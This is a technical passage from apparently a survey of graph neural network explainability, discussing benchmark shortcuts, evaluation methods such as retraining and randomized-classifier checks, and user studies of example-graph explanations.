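Faber and colleagues reported the classes separately on CYCLIQ, which makes the problem visible. Longa and colleagues use only the class with the best score when they rank methods and networks. This avoids penalizing a method for missing a motif that the classifier ignores, but it also hides real failures on the other class.

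The same summary gives two more reasons for a mismatch. A classifier with poor accuracy may not have learned the motif, so a low score would reflect the classifier rather than the explanation. Some architectures must also process nodes outside the motif, so a faithful explanation of them must include more than the motif.

### When part of the motif is enough

A classifier may also need only part of the motif. In BA-2motifs, neither the trees nor the cycles contain a triangle, so the roof of a house would be enough to identify the class. If a classifier used only the roof, a faithful explanation of it would have a recall of 0.5.

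Himmelhuber and colleagues tested this possibility on BA-Shapes. They gave a trained network different pieces of the graph around the left shoulder of a house and checked whether it still assigned the node to the right class. It did so in nearly all cases when given the whole house, and also when given only the triangle or the square. The network was about equally certain each time, as measured by entropy, which is low when most of the probability goes to one class. For shoulder nodes in general, average entropy was slightly lower with the full neighbourhood visible to the network (0.93) than with the house (0.96).

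In this experiment the network classifies nodes, and the shoulder is a role within the house, so the results do not carry over directly to BA-2motifs. But they show that a network can predict the correct class from only part of the motif that the dataset's makers declared to be the reason for that class.

As a remedy, Himmelhuber and colleagues propose running the trained network on several candidate motifs and using the one that gives the best predictions with the lowest entropy as the ground truth. The ground truth then depends on the network, as it should. But the network has to classify small fragments, which may be unlike its training data, and its predictions on them can be unreliable. In the same study, when GNNExplainer's explanations were cut down to six edges, the network changed its prediction for 66% of the nodes at the top of a house.

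### Rankings that ignore the classifier

A simple program can find the motifs in BA-2motifs without a classifier, with a precision and an AUC of 1 for both classes. It marks every edge whose removal leaves the graph connected, which works because removing any edge outside the house or cycle splits the graph in two, while removing one edge of the motif never does. On MUTAG, a search for nitro and amino groups also finds the exact ground truth for any molecule where it consists of those groups.

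Such rankings also do well on the older benchmarks. Chaszczewicz reports that in a 2022 study by Amara and co-workers, simple baselines almost always beat purpose-built explanation methods on the early artificial datasets. One baseline was PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walker would visit them.

An explanation can therefore get a perfect motif score even if it has nothing to do with the classifier. This is a particular concern for comparison with reference graphs, because a good measure of structural similarity could find what house graphs share and cycle graphs lack without using the classifier. Running the same comparison with a purely structural distance would show how much of the score depends on the trained network.

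### Labels that other information predicts

If something besides the motif predicts the label, a classifier may use that instead. In *Graph Label Alignment*, Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) measure how well two restricted views of a dataset predict its labels. For the first view, they remove the edges and average each graph's node features. For the second, they remove the node features and describe each graph by 48 numbers, including its size, its density and the distribution of neighbours per node. They train two simple classifiers on each view and average their accuracy.

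| Dataset | Features only | Structure only | Graph convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS (2,000 molecules) | 96.85% | 99.51% | 98.40% |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 69.65% | 86.69% | 71.28% |
| NCI1 | 59.75% | 68.45% | 68.30% |

On AIDS, the average atom features are almost enough to classify a molecule, so an accurate network may not need any particular substructure. On MUTAG, these features add little to the 66% accuracy of always answering "mutagenic", which is correct for 125 of the 188 molecules. Overall structure is the stronger alternative there. It predicts the label better than the graph network does, even though the 48 numbers describing it don't show which atoms are nitrogen or oxygen.

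Most motif tests use the larger set rather than the 188-molecule one, so these figures only suggest that the larger set may have the same problem. They also show what a classifier could use but not whether it does. Akula and colleagues found that the accuracy of a graph convolutional network across 19 datasets correlated strongly with both views (0.93 for features and 0.94 for structure). But the datasets have between two and 100 classes, and guessing correctly is much easier with two, so some of that correlation would appear anyway.

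BA-2motifs has no informative node features, which rules out the first shortcut. A network can still take the second, and Fontanesi and colleagues found one that did so by counting neighbours.

### Datasets with fewer shortcuts

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer built three new datasets in response to these problems. According to Chaszczewicz, no method they tested did well on all three. Agarwal and colleagues followed their recommendations in ShapeGGen, a program that generates artificial graphs with known explanations. It plants a motif in each of many small random graphs and joins these into one large graph. In the standard version the motif is a house, every node has one or two houses in its immediate neighbourhood, and the network must predict how many. The ground truth for a node is all the house nodes within the network's reach.

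Users can vary the motif, the graph size and the information in the node features, so they can test one difficulty at a time. On the standard version, random marking had an overlap of 0.148 with the ground truth. The best method, SubgraphX, which searches for an important connected subgraph, scored 0.324. GNNExplainer scored 0.102, less than random marking.

Some objections still apply to ShapeGGen. Each node has at least one house nearby, so neither class is defined by having no motif, but a network can still predict "one house" because it finds no second one. Four of the eleven node features in the standard version also depend on the label by design, so a network that relies on them can be right without detecting any house. Since the task is to classify nodes, the results do not directly test methods that compare whole graphs.

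Removing all the simple shortcuts from a dataset can make the task too hard for classifiers to learn, which leaves no correct decisions to explain. In the artificial Twins datasets, Akula and colleagues gave every class the same structures and the same collection of node features, so only the placement of the features on the structure reveals the label. Five types of network stayed near or below 50% accuracy on the two-class versions.

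### Removing the marked edges and retraining

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, test explanations without assuming that the motif is correct. They remove the highest-ranked 10% of edges from every training and test graph, continue training the classifier on the reduced graphs, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for larger shares, up to 90%. The score for a share $t$ is

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t)=1-\text{test accuracy after removing the share }t$$

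A high score means that the removed edges contained information the classifier could not replace. Retraining is essential because deleting edges produces graphs unlike those the classifier was first trained on. On a dataset of houses and grids, accuracy without retraining fell even when Amara and colleagues removed the edges outside the motif first. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same when they removed those edges first and fell sharply when they removed the motif first.

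The test supports the declared motifs to some extent, since removing them reduced accuracy and removing other edges first did not. But on BA-2motifs, MUTAG and every other dataset except one, removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much as removing the motif. Removing the edges selected by several methods, including occlusion and the explainer of Luo and colleagues, reduced accuracy less than removing random edges.

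Random removal is so effective on BA-2motifs because the motif breaks easily. By calculation, removing three of a house graph's 26 edges at random breaks the house in 56% of graphs, and removing eight breaks it in 92%. A ranking can therefore destroy the motif in almost every graph without identifying it, so the test is poor at separating a perfect explanation from a random one when the motif is fragile. Molecules are more robust. On MUTAG, the retrained classifier still reached 85% accuracy with half of the edges removed at random, which suggests that much of the information is redundant.

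Retraining can also undervalue a correct contrastive explanation. Suppose a method ranks the crossbar first in every house graph and some edge of the cycle first in every cycle graph. Removing the top-ranked edge turns the houses into cycles and the cycles into open chains. The retrained classifier can still separate the two classes perfectly, so its accuracy does not fall and the crossbar wrongly appears uninformative. Removing edges only from the house graphs would reveal the crossbar's importance, because both classes would then contain cycles.

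Amara and colleagues recommend their procedure for occasional validation because it requires retraining the classifier for every method and every share of edges. The procedure also measures whether the edges are useful to a classifier that has adapted to their absence, whereas the original classifier may have relied on edges that a retrained one can do without.

### Randomized classifiers and planted shortcuts

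An easier check is to replace the trained classifier with one whose weights are random. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot depend on what the classifier learned. Chaszczewicz describes the best-known version, which Adebayo and co-workers applied in 2018 to methods that highlight pixels in images. As a second check, they trained networks on random labels. Only two of the methods fully passed both checks, and the others produced similar-looking highlights whether or not the network had learned anything.

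This check is especially relevant to CoGE on BA-2motifs. Even with random weights, a network that adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours generally gives house nodes different embeddings from cycle nodes, so comparing those embeddings might find the house. A high motif score would then come from the structure of the graphs and the choice of references, not from training.

A method that fails the check may still depend on the classifier in other settings. Chaszczewicz cites later work by Yona and Greenfeld, who argue that the result depends on the combination of method, network and task. An untrained network can respond strongly to the relevant part of an input. The check is therefore most informative when an analyst repeats it on several datasets, including some where an untrained network's embeddings do not reveal the motif.

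An analyst can also plant a shortcut so that the real basis for the classifier's predictions is known. In BA-2motifs, for example, the analyst could give one base node in every house graph a distinctive feature, train a classifier on the modified dataset, and then move the feature to the cycle graphs without changing any edges. If the predictions follow the feature, the classifier relies on it, and the correct explanation of a "house" prediction is the node that has it. This correct explanation would get the lowest possible motif score because the node is outside the house motif.

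Common methods may not pass this test. Chaszczewicz reports a proof by Bilodeau and co-workers that a large family of methods, including integrated gradients, cannot in general identify such spurious features better than random guessing. CoGE could also fail, because its loss does not include the prediction. It could mark both the house and the planted feature as long as the embeddings still distinguish houses from cycles, even though only the planted feature affects the decision.

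## Whether example graphs help people understand a decision

A motif score compares an explanation with a declared answer and doesn't require a person to look at the explanation. Only experiments with people can show whether reference graphs make a decision easier to understand. Researchers have run many such experiments with images, but very few with graphs.

### What "understanding" can mean

The most direct measure of understanding is simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well people can predict a model's outputs given its explanations. The paper notes that early evaluations relied on controlled studies with people, which are hard to run on a large scale. In other experiments, participants try to spot the model's errors, or researchers check whether participants rely on the model only when it is right. In many, participants say how useful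 they found the explanation.

These measures can give different results. In the earlier example, a classifier labels a harmless molecule mutagenic because of its nitro group. A chemist who knows the molecule is harmless will spot the error when shown the label, but may wrongly expect "harmless" when asked to predict it. Someone who has learned that the classifier relies on nitro groups will predict the label without knowing whether the molecule is mutagenic.

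*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of bird classifiers, therefore scores the two abilities separately. A participant simulates the model successfully by picking the class it predicted, even if that class is wrong. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) asks participants to estimate both the true value and the AI's prediction in each case.

How well people feel they understand a decision can differ from how well they do. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, participants who saw the paper's own explanations were more confident when they were right (2.95 on average, on a scale with four options) than when they were wrong (2.32). Their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right, but not enough to replace a test. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results often disagree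 across trust, usability, understanding and performance.

BA-2motifs would be a poor dataset for such experiments. If the classifier is always right, participants have no errors to spot, and anyone who can recognise the house motif can predict the classifier's output without knowing how it works. A useful experiment needs a classifier that sometimes fails and a control group that sees no explanation.

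### Examples from one class or from several

The closest controlled comparison used photographs of birds. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (*PCNN*, 2023) showed lay participants a photograph, the species a classifier had predicted and five training images, then asked whether the prediction was right. For 33 participants, all five training images came from the predicted species. The other 27 saw one image from each of the classifier's five most probable species. Each participant judged 30 photographs from a pool in which half of the predictions were wrong.

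| | Five examples of the predicted species | One example from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Participants who saw examples of only the predicted species accepted most of the wrong predictions. The examples were those nearest to the photograph in the classifier's embeddings, so they tended to resemble it even when the predicted species was wrong. The same could happen with a misclassified molecule, whose nearest same-class references may seem to support the wrong prediction.

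Seeing several species made people more sceptical in general, but also better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. They accepted correct predictions 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones when they saw one species, and 29 points more often when they saw five.

However, the gain in overall accuracy depends on how often the classifier is wrong. This one was right for 88.59% of the test photographs, not half. If participants behaved the same way at that rate, their accuracy would be about 83% with examples from one species and 76% with examples from five, and they would do better by accepting every prediction. Examples from several classes would raise accuracy only if the classifier were wrong more than about 29% of the time.

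Example graphs could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong prediction does more harm than rejecting a correct one. For a classifier that gets one molecule in six wrong, as on the Mutagenicity dataset, accepting a wrong prediction would have to be about twice as harmful. That seems plausible when the mistake is calling a mutagenic compound safe.

### Trust without better judgement

The bird experiment supports the worry that a plausible example makes people trust a classifier without helping them judge it. *A Comprehensive Perspective* reports that examples often led people to rely more on an AI's predictions, even incorrect ones. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in favour of similar examples, but the advantage they mention, that people found these examples more convincing, is not necessarily a good thing.

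*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) reports a study of 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a platform where a program tries to recognise people's sketches. The study compared showing users examples of the object they meant to draw with showing them similar-looking examples of other objects. When the program failed to recognise a sketch, users who saw examples of the intended object felt that they understood the program better and thought it more capable, despite the failure. Examples of other objects did not always improve users' opinion of the program, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations.

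There is also evidence that same-class examples can help people notice mistakes. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared three nearest neighbours with heatmaps, which highlight parts of an image, on the large ImageNet collection. The neighbours helped people more than heatmaps did on easy and hard images, but not on those of medium difficulty. When the classifier was wrong and unsure, even the nearest examples of its predicted class often looked different from the image, so people could see the mistake. Heatmaps often highlighted only the main object, whether the classifier was right or wrong.

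The two results are consistent if same-class examples reveal errors only when the classes look different. House graphs and cycle graphs look very similar, so the bird experiment probably applies better to them.

Examples from other classes are not enough on their own either. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022), participants predicted how similar a model would rate two sentences. One participant found it hard to judge from dissimilar pairs alone, because those pairs showed many differences but not what counted as similar. Another wanted one similar pair and one dissimilar pair. *AIDE* (2024) combines examples with the same label and the opposite label, but its study asked only 33 people to rate their usefulness and had no control group.

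Showing graphs of another class may help people catch errors, which is a better reason to show them than the common argument that people naturally explain things by contrast. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested that argument on 100 short biographies labelled by occupation. People marked largely the same words whether or not the question named an alternative occupation. This may not hold for BA-2motifs, where naming the alternative narrows the answer from the whole house to its crossbar.

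### Studies with graphs and chemists

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), an early survey, warned that human evaluations are slow and subjective and lack a ground truth, and recommended automatic metrics. This view may partly explain why there are so few user studies of graph explanations.

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study discussed here. Its method explains how a GNN classifies the nodes of a large graph. It selects representative nodes by their embeddings, and a language model then writes a rule describing what the nodes around each one have in common. Sixty people with a computing or engineering background and some knowledge of machine learning compared a written rule with a picture of a subgraph for five classes of node. The researchers left node features out of the rules to keep the content of the two formats similar.

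Participants preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the picture. For one question, the researchers deliberately used a small, simple subgraph. On that question, 36 participants chose the text and 24 chose the picture, a difference that was not statistically significant. Armgaan and colleagues take this as a sign that people were not simply biased towards text. The evidence for that is weak, since the text's 60% share on this question is not far below its 68% share on the other four.

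The study measured only preference. Participants read in the instructions that there were "no right or wrong answers", and nobody had to predict what the GNN would do. The pictures also explained a whole class, so participants never compared a target graph with reference graphs. The result still suggests showing a pair of graphs with a sentence that names the difference between them, because viewers have to work out the general rule themselves from a picture alone.

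*Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (Musiał, Zieliński and Danel, 2025) reports a study of people with at least a master's degree in chemistry. For each of 19 compounds, they saw nine versions of the molecule with about half of the atoms highlighted, and chose the one that best showed which atoms make the compound soluble in water. In two of the nine, the highlighting was random. The researchers' method, SEAL, which scores whole chemical fragments, received the most votes for 14 of the 19 compounds.

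But the question was about the compound, not the classifier. If a network predicted solubility for a bad reason, the chemists would have preferred an explanation that matched their knowledge to a faithful one. SEAL's highlights and those of the other methods also explained different models, because SEAL is itself a network.

*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) reports informal conversations with chemists about counterfactual explanations of a mutagenic molecule. The chemists preferred the one from CF² because it removed the entire nitro group. Chemists think in functional groups, so they may prefer an explanation that removes a whole group even if one that removes less is closer to the classifier's boundary.

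No published study seems to have tested the effect of showing people a target graph beside both same-class and different-class references. A suitable experiment would have four groups, who see no references, only same-class references, only different-class references, or both. All participants would then predict the classifier's output for new graphs, including some that it misclassifies.

Some researchers now use AI models in place of participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives a model an AI's prediction and the two nearest training examples, and instructs it to answer like a person in a user study. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* finds that models used this way can answer without relying on the explanation. For instance, a capable model might classify the molecule on its own. If it reads the graphs as lists of edges, it also avoids the difficulties people have with drawings.

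### How drawings mislead

A graph has no fixed appearance, because its nodes can go anywhere on the page. In *Visual Similarity Perception of Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2017), Ballweg, Pohl and colleagues asked 20 people to group drawings of 69 small graphs by how similar they looked. The graphs had six to nine nodes, arranged in levels, and no path along the arrows led back to the node where it started.

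People sorted the graphs mainly by the number of levels, the number of nodes on each level and the overall shape. They separated some graphs with identical structure because one drawing leaned left and its mirror image leaned right. They also grouped together graphs with very different edges when the nodes were in similar places. On average, they rated the groups as easy to form and were confident that they would form them again.

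This suggests that people may have trouble comparing houses and cycles. If the five nodes are in the same positions, the motifs differ by only one line, and these participants overlooked differences of that kind. Two house graphs with different layouts may seem to have nothing in common. However, the participants were not looking for a particular difference, and highlighting might have helped them. Chemists may also have less trouble with molecules, because they draw rings and functional groups in standard ways.

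Size adds to the problem. Armgaan and colleagues point out that the neighborhood within two steps of a node in a large network can contain thousands of nodes, far too many to take in. Even two 25-node graphs have 625 possible node pairs, and if the graphs aren't aligned, the viewer has to work out which nodes correspond.

### Drawing graphs for comparison

Using the same layout method for every graph removes some accidental differences between the drawings. *What Would a Graph Look Like in This Layout?* (2017) did this in an experiment where participants picked the three graphs most similar to a target from a set of nine. But the same method can still put matching nodes in different places, so it is better to align those nodes.

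Methods for comparing graphs often also align them. Optimal transport and edit distance both indicate which nodes correspond, so a program can draw the target first, put each reference node where its counterpart is, and colour the edges that differ. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) applied a similar idea to photographs by showing people which parts of an image match parts of its neighbours. Placing poorly matched nodes in the same position would suggest a similarity that doesn't exist, so the display should leave them out of line or mark them.

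Microsoft's design guidance also warns against showing too many or too few examples, and against using similarity measures that mean nothing to users. CoGE uses 20 references, but a viewer does not need to see them all. The display could show one or two from each class and state how many references in each class contain the marked part. A count such as "in nine of ten mutagenic references and one of ten harmless ones" gives the viewer evidence that a single pair of drawings cannot provide.

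Colours need a common scale if readers are to compare them across graphs. *MolExplain* (Dhararag and Cashman, 2026) describes a tool that shades the parts of a molecule by their contribution to a prediction. The tool rescales the shades for each molecule, so the same deep red can stand for a large contribution in one and a small one in another. Dhararag and Cashman warn that the shades are not comparable across predictions, which would make them misleading in a side-by-side display.

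Even two well-aligned graphs may differ in a dozen places, and comparing them doesn't show which difference changed the class. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with house prices. It changes a comparable house into the target house step by step, showing how the model's estimate changes. People estimated values more accurately with these steps than with unadjusted examples.

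A graph display could do the same by turning a cycle graph into the target house graph one edit at a time, with the predicted class shown under each drawing. The viewer would see whether the class changes when the crossbar appears or when a branch of the tree moves. However, the intermediate graphs would have to resemble the training data, and many intermediate molecules could not exist.
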